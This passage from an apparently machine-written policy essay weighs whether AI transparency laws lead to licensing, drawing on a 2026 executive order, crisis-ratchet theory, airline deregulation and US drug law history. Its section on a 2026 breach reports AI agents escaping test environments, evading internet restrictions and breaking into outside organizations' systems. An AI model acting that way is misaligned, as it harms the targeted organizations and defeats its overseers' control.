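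Volokh thinks voters can reasonably hold such aims against a modest bill. A group that already wants licensing is likely to ask for it again after winning a reporting law, and will look stronger when it does. Someone with little time to study AI policy might therefore oppose anything the group proposes unless the benefits are large. But this rule of thumb would also lead them to reject proposals that opponents of licensing like, such as the one Ball wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo. Blocking a modest bill can also backfire because, as Volokh acknowledges, a public that wants something done may demand a much stronger law.

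### The 2026 debate on clearance before release

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, considered making companies submit their models for federal review before release. An official compared it to the review of new drugs. In April, Anthropic had announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory.

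The administration retreated within weeks. A later draft made review voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days. Trump called off the signing on May 21, telling reporters he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China (CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*). The order he signed on June 2 invites companies to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Under one clause, nothing in the testing program authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Sacks, who had lobbied against the earlier text, called the changes "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases (CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*).

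This episode is evidence against the idea that reporting leads to licensing. Officials considered mandatory review because one model alarmed them, even though no federal transparency law for frontier models existed. Opponents of licensing therefore can't count on preventing it by defeating transparency bills.

But the order could also be a first step toward licensing. It directs federal agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and use it to decide which models qualify for review. Officials who run these tests will gain the skills and equipment that mandatory review would need. On Volokh's cost-lowering argument, this voluntary program therefore prepares the way for licensing more directly than California's incident reports do. The clause against licensing limits how officials can interpret the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

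Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the order for being voluntary but saw a "dangerous precedent" in how much discretion it gave the head of the National Security Agency. The government could use that discretion against a company it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. This concern seems justified, since the administration's use of export controls against Fable 5 that month showed it could stop a model without a licensing law.

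### Who would gain from stricter rules

The second claim, that regulation protects large companies, has a long history in economics. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few companies but cost each customer only a few dollars, so only the companies organize. Among other evidence, he found that US states in the 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks competed more directly with railroads.

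Bruce Yandle added an explanation of why such rules attract public support. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is named after two groups that benefited from laws closing liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers gained a day without legal competition. The two groups never had to meet, and a politician could please both while mentioning only the Baptists. In AI policy, safety advocates would be the Baptists and the largest developers the bootleggers. Yandle's theory helps explain why a rule passes, but we can't use it to judge whether the rule is good, because the Baptists may be right about the harm.

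SB 53 fits the theory badly because OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it. But Stigler's argument also applies when an industry wants weak rules. The June order became less demanding after industry lobbying, and CyberScoop reports that the order gives AI companies significant influence over which models qualify for testing.

Fixed costs are a better reason to worry about startups. Suppose a full set of reporting duties costs any company $5 million a year, and a law like SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most of these duties, leaving them with $500,000 in costs. All the figures in the table except the threshold are invented.

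| Company's annual revenue | Cost if everyone has the full duties | Share of revenue | Cost with a $500 million threshold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | 10% | $0.5 million | 1% |
| $600 million | $5 million | 0.83% | $5 million | 0.83% |
| $20 billion | $5 million | 0.025% | $5 million | 0.025% |

Without the threshold, the startup pays 400 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest company. With it, the startup still pays 40 times as large a share, but a cost of 1% of revenue is much less likely to ruin it. The threshold creates a smaller problem for a company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million, because its costs rise by $4.5 million, but few AI companies would stop growing to avoid that.

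Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* argues that established companies with large legal departments can manage a complicated mix of state laws, while startups with little capital can't. This is a fair objection to laws that apply to everyone, but it is much weaker against frontier safety laws whose main duties begin at $500 million.

Licensing would burden companies mainly by delaying their releases. Suppose the startup in the table has a single product and spends $10 million a month more than it earns. Waiting 90 days for approval would cost it $30 million, or 60% of its annual revenue. The largest company would keep selling its older models while it waited. Legislators could exempt small companies from licensing too, but a small company might train a dangerous model, and exempting it would defeat the purpose of checking models before release. A revenue threshold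 is harder to defend in a licensing law than in a disclosure law, so startups could lose the protection they have now if reporting led to licensing.

### OpenAI's call for regulation

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned against a patchwork of state AI rules and argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". A year later, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked California to add requirements to SB 53. Developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez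 that the proposed rules could become a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied more widely, but that they might still be necessary.

OpenAI went further on September 9, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reporting (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The rules would apply to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories, not to startups. Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. He wrote that the bills could "help build momentum for federal action", the effect that opponents of small first steps fear.

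The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists mandatory evaluation gates before deployment among OpenAI's requests. But Lehane describes such a gate only as a step OpenAI took for its own Astra model. He does want governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. That would be a binding safety standard, but not a requirement to get a license before each release.

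Some evidence supports the cynical view that OpenAI acted out of self-interest. It had already paid for much of the monitoring it wanted the law to require, so a mandate would cost it less than it would cost a rival that hadn't. A startup would be exempt only until it reached the frontier, which is also when it would become a serious competitor. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also had reason to expect new rules and to want to help write them.

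However, the proposed rules would apply to OpenAI from the first day. Lehane supports a duty to notify any organization whose systems a company's models break into, and OpenAI would have had to give such notice repeatedly in 2026. The proposal also exempts the companies that a barrier to entry would normally keep out. Its effect on competition would depend on details it leaves open, such as who writes the tests and how much a newcomer must spend to pass them. Congress had passed no such law by December, so the proposal had not yet improved safety or protected incumbents.

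### How to keep a modest law modest

Thresholds are the most direct way to protect small companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI laws cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. This would spare most startups but could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

A threshold based on computing power needs revision as algorithms improve. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, in four years a developer could match a model that needs 10^26 operations today using an eighth of the computing power. Legislators will miss capable models if they keep the threshold, but lowering it will bring in smaller companies, which critics will see as another small step towards regulating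 everyone. SB 53 leaves this decision to the legislature, so opponents will at least get a public vote.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, would make supporters show that the reports had been useful. It would also answer the complaint that nobody ever repeals such laws. But it can't guarantee a smaller law. The end date in the 1965 cigarette act led Congress to pass stricter federal rules, and an AI disaster shortly before a renewal vote could have the same effect.

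Volokh suggests other safeguards. Legal limits on later government action can make people more willing to accept a first step. A federal ceiling on state AI rules would be one such limit. Legislators can also pair a new duty with a concession to its opponents, so that neither side looks like the clear winner and gains momentum. Opponents can insist on a fair way to evaluate the law while the bill's supporters still need their votes. Otherwise, if several years pass without a catastrophe, supporters may credit the law for a result that would have happened anyway and argue for more regulation.

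Some optimists already accept a limited first step. The Reason Foundation prefers SB 53 to SB 1047 because SB 53 leaves room for experimentation and could produce the information legislators need to respond to demonstrated risks. Even Thierer (2025), who told Congress to preempt state rules for frontier models, wanted federal standards bodies to oversee the safety of those models and was open to giving them more authority and funding. His position shows that someone can oppose state regulation without opposing all oversight, though it is in tension with his earlier warning that specialized regulators are easily captured.

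The Reason Foundation's main worry is that the reports will become a formality. Large developers must file regular risk summaries even when nothing has changed, and officials may never analyze them. If that happens, the foundation warns, legislators may turn to "heavier tools". People who expect AI to prove safe therefore have a reason to want informative reports, because empty ones would leave them with little evidence against a licensing bill.

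## Whether crises make government grow for good

Volokh's slippery slopes are mostly gradual, but after a disaster legislators could move from requiring incident reports to requiring licenses in one session. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises explain much of the growth of American government in the twentieth century. In each war or depression, government took new powers. Afterwards it gave up only some of them, because people had come to accept the rest.

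### The ratchet

Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, divides each episode into five stages:

1. Before the crisis, government grows at its normal rate.
2. When the crisis begins, government suddenly expands.
3. The new powers stay in place while the crisis lasts.
4. Government shrinks, but not all the way.
5. Normal growth resumes from a higher level.

Whether a crisis made government grow for good depends on how large government would have become without it. Suppose an index of government size starts at 100 and normally grows 2% a year, so it would reach about 122 after ten years. If a crisis pushes it to 200 and it falls back to 140 by year ten, the ratchet accounts for about 18 of the 40 points of growth. If it falls to 115, there is no ratchet, although government is still larger than when the crisis began. If the index is above its normal growth path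 at year ten but later returns to it, the crisis had only a temporary effect.

Higgs explains the sudden expansion partly by hidden costs. In an emergency, people want quick action and have little time to examine the government's plans. If the government paid for everything through taxes, voters would soon see the price, so it gives orders instead. Conscription makes an army look cheaper than it is, because the government doesn't have to pay enough to attract volunteers.

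Government keeps some of its new powers after a crisis partly because agencies and the people they serve defend them, but Higgs thinks beliefs matter too. People who live under wartime controls see that elections still take place and churches stay open, so they find warnings about those controls less credible. Officials also learn to run the controls more smoothly, and some people build careers around them.

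Gold is one of his examples. In the economic crisis of the 1890s, President Cleveland kept the dollar convertible into gold even though doing so badly hurt him politically. In 1917 Congress gave the president wartime power to restrict dealings in gold and foreign currency, and Woodrow Wilson used it to prohibit unlicensed gold exports. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt relied on the same act to close the banks, the first of several steps that ended the gold standard at home. Higgs suggests that the wartime restrictions had made influential people more willing to accept those steps. He offers this as a hypothesis for historians to check in private papers and congressional debates, but the legal connection is clear, because Roosevelt used a power that Congress had granted for an earlier emergency.

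An older theory concerns taxes. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman described a "displacement effect" in their 1961 study of British public spending. In normal times, people's idea of a tolerable tax burden limits government spending. A war makes them accept higher taxes, and they keep accepting them in peacetime, so the government can afford things it already wanted to do. Higgs focuses more on the government's power over economic decisions and how people change their minds about it. His version fits AI licensing better, since licensing would need very little tax money.

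Peacock and Wiseman were fairly cautious about their theory and didn't claim that displacement must always be upward. They also noted that British government spending grew so fast just before the First World War that, had it kept growing at that rate until 1955, government's share of the economy would have been about as large as it actually was.

### Tests on spending

Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, looked for ratchets in US federal spending since 1800. At first, the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression seemed to have left spending permanently higher. After he allowed for war-related spending and for serial correlation (the tendency of one year's figure to resemble the last), only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression were still clear. Both were closely associated with a general acceleration in federal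 spending early in the twentieth century, and Holcombe concluded that this acceleration, rather than the ratchets, needed explaining.

One possible reply is Higgs's suggestion that crises may also speed up normal growth. High wartime taxes, for example, could have prepared people to pay for a welfare state. But Holcombe (1997), in *Federal Government Growth Before the New Deal*, dates the start of modern federal growth to the Progressive Era, before the First World War. If that is right, the war may have added to the acceleration but didn't start it.

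Comparisons with other times and places are also mixed. The recessions of the 1890s were nearly as severe as the Depression, yet government spending per person rose by only 3.3% a year in the 1890s, compared with 12.1% in the 1930s. A crisis alone is therefore not enough to make government grow. Higgs accepts this, since he thinks the response depends on what people already believe. In an exchange on the economics site Econlib (2014), Tyler Cowen argued that Sweden developed a large government although it stayed out of both world wars. The reply was that Sweden had crises anyway, and that its spending trend changed in the 1930s and only partly reversed after the Second World War. This reply is fair, but the theory is hard to refute if a country can have a wartime crisis without being at war.

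Econlib's *Government Spending* objects that a ratchet can't explain why US government spending has grown steadily since 1953. This objection applies only to the view that crises cause all government growth, and Higgs assumes that government also grows in normal times.

### Measuring regulation

Spending is a poor measure of regulatory power. An AI licensing agency that cost $70 million a year would add about a thousandth of 1% to a federal budget of $7 trillion, yet it could stop the release of a product worth billions. Higgs likewise distinguishes a government that spends a lot on its traditional tasks from one that makes more of the economy's decisions. Researchers who relied on spending could see a ratchet where government had gained no new authority, or miss one where it had gained a great deal.

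Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello point out that counting rules, or pages in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish them, gives every regulatory action the same weight regardless of its economic significance. A rule that abolishes a license also adds to the page count, even though it reduces regulation.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has a related theory that Congress always responds to a financial crisis with new legislation, which adds to the existing rules instead of replacing them. She tests it in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), using 25 important banking statutes from 1927 to 2010 and three crises: the Depression, the savings and loan crisis of 1984 to 1991, and the global financial crisis of 2007 to 2010. She counts a statute as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end.

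Ten statutes met that definition. Congress passed about one every two years in the crisis periods and one every four years at other times. One of Romano's tests shows that the crisis-driven laws cluster in time, but this is weak evidence because she had selected them by date. In a better test, which covers all 25 statutes, the odds of Congress passing one in a given year were nearly four times as high in a crisis period, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013).

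Using measures of legal restrictions and complexity, she also finds that the crisis laws contained more regulation and that more regulation followed them. The effect was considerably weaker for one of the three crises. These results support Higgs's claim that crises expand government more strongly than his claim that the expansion lasts, because the rules a law adds can later be removed.

Romano gives several reasons to expect the rules to last. Congress has little time to reopen a subject it thinks it has settled. Banks that have paid to comply have less reason to seek repeal, particularly if the rules deter new competitors. Preventing a banking crisis may be worth a great deal, so she doesn't conclude that the extra regulation was a mistake, but she worries that Congress writes these laws when it knows least about what went wrong. In a talk the same month, *Empirical Foundations of the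 Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2024), she recalled her proposal that crisis-driven financial laws should expire unless Congress renews them.

*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, a study of COVID-19 rules, claims to find a ratchet in US state regulation. State restrictions grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% between 2020 and 2021, with most of the increase in Democratic states. But the pandemic was still going on in 2021, so these figures can't show whether the restrictions outlasted the emergency.

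### Airlines and trucks

Airline and trucking deregulation is the best evidence that Congress can abolish powers it granted in a crisis. During the Depression, Congress gave federal agencies control over who could run an interstate trucking company or airline and what they could charge. The Interstate Commerce Commission got these powers over trucking in 1935, and a new agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board got them over airlines in 1938.

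The Civil Aeronautics Board ran the kind of licensing that AI companies fear, and it protected incumbents. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start a major domestic airline and approved none of them. Yet Congress voted in 1978 to phase out control of routes and fares, and the board closed at the end of 1984. In 1980 Congress removed most of the barriers to starting a trucking company, and the number of licensed carriers roughly doubled within a decade.

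According to the theories of entrenchment, deregulation should have failed. Most large airlines initially opposed it, as did the trucking companies and the truck drivers' union. But Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board from 1977, wanted to remove its controls, and so did politicians as different as Gerald Ford and Edward Kennedy. They also had unusually clear evidence, because airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged about half as much as interstate airlines did over similar distances.

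Airline deregulation is partly consistent with Higgs's account, because he expects government to give up some of what it gained, and the controls lasted about forty years. But it refutes the stronger claim that nobody ever repeals a licensing system. It also suggests that repeal requires an observable comparison, since people could compare regulated and unregulated fares on any day. A license for frontier models would be harder to judge, because nobody can observe the disasters it prevented. A federal ceiling on state rules would also remove the kind of comparison between states that Texas provided for fares.

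When Congress abolished control of airline fares, it kept federal safety rules for aircraft and pilots. That made the repeal easier to defend, because nobody had to argue that flying was safe enough without inspections. An AI license would be a safety rule, so its opponents would need to win the harder argument that AI is safe enough without it.

### What a reporting law adds in an emergency

A reporting law could make a crisis response larger by giving legislators an existing law to extend. SB 53 already defines the companies and incidents it covers and names an office to receive reports. Within weeks of a disaster, legislators could pass an amendment that widens the definitions and gives the office power to stop a model. Without SB 53, they would first have to write the definitions and choose an office, and the public might lose interest before they finished.

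Higgs's cases show governments reusing old texts in this way. In 1918 the War Labor Board protected workers' right to organize in order to prevent strikes in war industries. The industrial recovery act of 1933 contained almost the same protections. After the Supreme Court struck that act down, Congress passed them again in 1935, when they had little to do with winning a war.

But an emergency law will probably be worse if officials have to improvise it. In its summary of *Radical Optionality*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulating now but quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal authority they may need. These take years to create, so a government that waits for a crisis will have to act without them. After a meeting on containment failures in August 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the institute called for mandatory reporting,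 powers to investigate and a defined government response "in place before the next major incident".

Both arguments can be correct. Preparation makes officials more likely to act, because acting is easier, and it can also help them target their response. Whether this is a ratchet depends on what they have prepared. Records of past incidents could show that a failure was rare or that one company's carelessness caused it, which would be a reason for restraint, while a legal power to shut down models provides no such information.

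LawAI also describes a way for legislators to decide on stronger rules before a crisis. Under an "automatability trigger", a safety law would take effect only once AI could make compliance cheap. In its example, a law restricting exports of risky models would take effect after an official confirmed that an automated system could identify the covered models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model. This protects companies from premature costs, but the trigger depends on the cost of compliance rather than evidence of danger. LawAI also acknowledges that an official who disliked the law could delay the finding.

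US drug disasters are a more direct comparison, because Congress already had drug laws to amend at the time. The attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test for AI so far.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. OpenAI said on July 21 that it was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But it was far smaller than the wars and depressions Higgs studied, and nobody is known to have died.

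The companies acted first. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic, which had found that its own models had broken into three organizations, halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. After another agent got around its internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, Reuters reported. No law required these pauses, so the companies could end them when they chose.

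Congressional inquiries followed in September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He called its leaders' decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Democrats and Republicans made separate demands for information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

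Hawley then held a hearing on September 30, which OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to attend. Hawley asked why AI developers shouldn't be liable under the ordinary principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's existing law against unauthorized computer access. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

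The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry became public at about the same time. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach may not have prompted it.

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also began before the breach. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the draft behind it in early June. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's November revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The breach may well have influenced those additions. Also in November, more than two dozen House members joined a new AI safety caucus that plans to help write bills and assess the causes of future incidents.

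Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll doesn't show how many were thinking of Hugging Face, because the question combined AI safety with local disputes over data centers. Midterm elections also usually go against the president's party. The new majority has other reasons to act. Senator Maggie Hassan plans hearings after government testers got four leading chatbots to produce information useful for planning terrorist attacks, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

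| Response | Legal power | Under way before OpenAI's announcement on July 21? |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | None; voluntary | No |
| Senate investigation and hearing | Existing | No, though Hawley had backed AI licensing in 2023 |
| FTC inquiry | Existing | Yes, according to Axios |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Existing | No |
| Federal reporting and audit duties in the FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yes, in the June draft |
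| Mandatory testing and emergency shutdowns in California | Proposed | In part; the vetoed SB 1047 had required audits and the ability to shut a model down |

By the start of December, Congress had granted no new power over frontier developers in response to the breach, and the White House accord was voluntary. At the federal level, the episode had barely reached Higgs's second stage. Much of the activity used older powers or revived older plans. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in 2027, a study that classifies laws by date, as Romano's did, would probably count it as crisis-driven, even though its sponsors drafted it before the crisis.

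So far, SB 53 has been more useful as a text to build on than as a source of legal powers. California's government and OpenAI both responded to the breach by proposing additions to it, which was easier than drafting a new law. But the Attorney General sued under general laws rather than SB 53, and the Office of Emergency Services has played no visible part in the response.

Officials also disagree about what kind of problem the breach revealed. Attorney General Rob Bonta called it the "predictable result" of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. On that view, lawsuits and liability could be enough. California's expert panel recommended testing and shutdown powers, which make more sense if careful companies could also lose control of their models. If California adopts a shutdown power, the proper test of Higgs's theory will come only after the alarm has faded, when legislators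 can ask whether they still need the power and whether they are willing to give it up.

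## US food and drug law, 1906 to 1962

In 1906 Congress regulated what drug companies could print on their labels. From 1962 no company could sell a new drug until a federal agency had agreed that it was safe and effective. People who want transparency laws to lead to binding rules can cite this history as an encouraging example, while those who fear licensing can cite it as a warning. The 1938 and 1962 drug laws both followed drug disasters, so the history is also relevant to Higgs's claim that crises make government grow permanently.

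| | 1906 act | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must do before it sells a new drug | Nothing | File evidence that the drug is safe | File evidence that the drug is safe and effective |
| If the agency does nothing | The company can sell the drug | The company can sell it after 60 days, or up to 180 if the agency asks for more time | The company can't sell it |
| If the evidence is inadequate | The company can sell the drug | The agency can block it by acting in time | The drug stays off the market |

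### The 1906 act and its gaps

The Pure Food and Drug Act was six pages long. According to FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981), it banned adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from interstate trade and let the government take offenders to court, but gave companies few positive duties. Drug labels had to disclose about a dozen ingredients, including alcohol, opium and cocaine. A company could usually keep the rest of its recipe secret if the label contained no false statement and the drug was as strong and pure as claimed.

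Under the 1906 act, even a lethal medicine was legal if it met its own stated standard and had an accurate label, according to Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court weakened the act further. The government had accused Johnson of misbranding tablets he sold as a cure for cancer. The Court held that the ban on false labels covered statements about a drug's identity and contents, but not promises about what it would cure.

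Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned "false and fraudulent" claims of a cure. The government therefore had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, and a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy did not break the law. According to Cavers, officials needed ten years and $75,000 to get tuberculosis claims off the label of a remedy that had started out as a horse liniment. They also failed to convict the maker of Banbar, a horsetail weed extract sold to diabetics, although anyone who took it instead of insulin could die.

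SB 53 also excuses false statements made in good faith, but only if they were reasonable, so it gives a careless AI developer less protection than drug law at the time gave a careless seller of horsetail weed.

By 1933 Congress had made only five changes to the 1906 act. One updated the name of a government department. Another set a uniform federal rule on weights and measures for food manufacturers, who were worried by differing state laws. Critics inside and outside the enforcement agency had pointed out the act's defects, but one administration after another ignored them.

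### A bill without licensing

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, organized a group to write a replacement for the 1906 law. Most of its members were government lawyers and officials of the agency by then called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and most of the ideas came from the FDA. Cavers, a law professor, was one of three outside advisers. Their bill would have banned drugs that were dangerous when used as directed, along with claims that contradicted general medical opinion. It also covered advertising and cosmetics.

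The bill did not require approval before sale. Cavers thought a licensing system would protect consumers much better, but considered it politically impossible and doubted that anyone yet knew how to run one.

Senator Royal Copeland, a physician, introduced the bill in June 1933 without having read all of it. Congress then argued about it for five years. Newspapers and magazines feared losing advertising revenue, and few covered the bill. Cavers found only one front-page story in the *New York Times*, about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, so it put together an exhibit of harmful and useless products that it had little or no power to stop. A columnist named the exhibit the "Chamber of Horrors".

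Cavers also writes that the affected industries expected some law to pass, so they wanted one that left their business practices alone but persuaded the public that Congress had solved the problem. He was their opponent and calls himself a biased judge, but his account is unusually direct testimony that companies wanted a weak law as a substitute for a strong one. They were also wary of killing the bill, because consumers might conclude that the industries couldn't survive regulation, and the bill's supporters would return with another one.

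The bill's supporters disagreed about how much to concede. When Copeland introduced a softer version in 1934, allies of the group Consumers' Research called it "emasculated". Many liberal organizations gave up on the bill and therefore did little to prevent much more damaging changes later. Women's organizations were also disappointed but worked harder, and Cavers gives them much of the credit for the final act. This episode supports Salib's advice to take the bill on offer, at least when holding out means leaving the bargaining to industry.

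### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug. The solvent was diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company's pharmacist checked the mixture for appearance, flavor and fragrance. Animal tests or a search of the published research would have revealed the danger.

The Elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The FDA sent almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the rest of the drug, and recovered over 234 of the 240 gallons. Less than six gallons had caused all the deaths. The agency's only legal ground for seizing the product was its name, because an "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't.

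Copeland's original bill would have given the FDA better grounds for seizing the drug. But Cavers admits that the bill might not have prevented the disaster, since the agency would still have acted only after the drug was on sale.

Copeland therefore introduced a separate bill to ban the sale of a new drug until the Secretary of Agriculture, who then oversaw the FDA, had found that it was not unsafe. The Senate passed it in May 1938 without debate, but Congress enacted a House version that didn't require this finding. A company had to file its safety studies, the drug's ingredients and composition, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label, and provide samples on request. The application took effect after 60 days unless the Secretary refused it or extended the review to at most 180 days.

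A company could therefore sell a new drug if the FDA did not respond by the deadline, as was later true of new chemicals under the 1976 act. But the drug law put more of the burden of proof on the company. The Secretary could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate or if there was too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. Unlike a chemical company, a drug company that skipped its tests could expect to be refused unless the FDA missed the deadline.

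### How much the disaster explains

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, uses the 1938 act to test what it calls the "tragedy narrative", a rival to theories of regulatory capture. In this narrative, a shocking event shows the public the harm an unregulated market can do, and the outcry forces politicians to act.

Carpenter thinks the tragedy narrative leaves out the FDA's role. In his later book, *Reputation and Power*, he argues that the agency and its allies in Congress were the main cause of the 1938 and 1962 reforms because they shaped how the public understood each crisis. The Elixir deaths got limited press coverage at first, according to a former FDA employee's review of the book in Asterisk. Public sympathy grew after a report coauthored by the Department of Agriculture, the FDA's parent department, drew attention to the death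 of a young white girl. The recall also helped by showing Congress that the agency was competent.

The timing fits this view, since the bill was more than four years old when people began to die. By 1937 its supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments, and Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the deaths "hastened" the bill's enactment. Cavers had seldom doubted that some law would pass. Opposition continued after the deaths. In June 1938 the House approved a clause, written to please apple growers, that Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace said would practically nullify the bill. Negotiators softened the clause before the final vote.

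But the FDA's having a bill ready doesn't explain the most important rule, approval of drugs before sale. The Asterisk review says the FDA had been seeking that power for some time before the Elixir disaster. If so, it left the power out of the bill it helped write in 1933. FDA's *Part II*, a history of the agency, lists food standards, factory inspections and control of advertising among the agency's aims in the early 1930s, but not approval before sale. That list is incomplete, but Cavers, who was present for the drafting, traces the new-drug clause directly to the Elixir.

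The disaster seems to explain why companies had to file safety evidence before selling a drug, while the agency's preparation explains most of the rest of the act. The two also reinforced each other. The Senate was willing to pass the drug clause by itself, so Congress would probably have regulated new drugs in 1938 without a larger bill. It is much less clear that Congress would have dealt with cosmetics, medical devices or false labels that year.

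### From prices to proof that drugs work

The next reform grew out of an inquiry into drug prices by Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee. From 1959 the subcommittee heard evidence that companies were slightly changing existing drugs, patenting the results and promoting them with exaggerated claims. Doctors had little reason to be skeptical because their patients paid for the drugs. A former medical director of a drug company testified that drug companies "market so many of their failures", whereas most industries have to sell only their successes.

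Kefauver's bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in Europe, but Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market. She did this under the 1938 act by repeatedly finding the company's application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock. In July the *Washington Post* published her story. Carpenter found that Kefauver's staff had leaked it to help the bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments in October.

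The amendments changed the law in several ways, which Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, summarizes:

- A company has to prove that a new drug is effective, meaning that it does what the company claims, as well as safe.
- The FDA no longer has a deadline after which an application takes effect automatically.
- A company must submit its plans for tests on people, and the FDA can change or stop them.
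- Advertising can claim only the effects that the company has established before the FDA, and must summarize side effects.

Thalidomide was unsafe, and the FDA had been responsible for drug safety since 1938. But the main changes of 1962 concerned whether drugs work, as the Cato Institute (2024) points out. Kefauver had used a safety scare to rescue a bill about something else, which is the kind of behavior that people who fear a regulatory ratchet expect.

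Some of the amendments did address thalidomide. Its manufacturer had given the drug to American doctors for experimental use, and the old law barely regulated such experiments. The automatic deadline was also a weakness, since a less stubborn official might have let it pass without objecting. Kefauver had collected evidence of ineffective drugs for years before Congress had a reason to discuss thalidomide.

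The 1962 amendments also applied to drugs that had reached the market since 1938, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review those drugs. By 1984 the FDA had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

### Fewer new drugs

The economist Peltzman asked whether patients were better off. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

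To estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, he built a model of the earlier period. In it, companies want a certain number of formulas on the market, which depends on past sales of prescriptions and doctors' services. Each year they close part of the gap between that number and the number already available:

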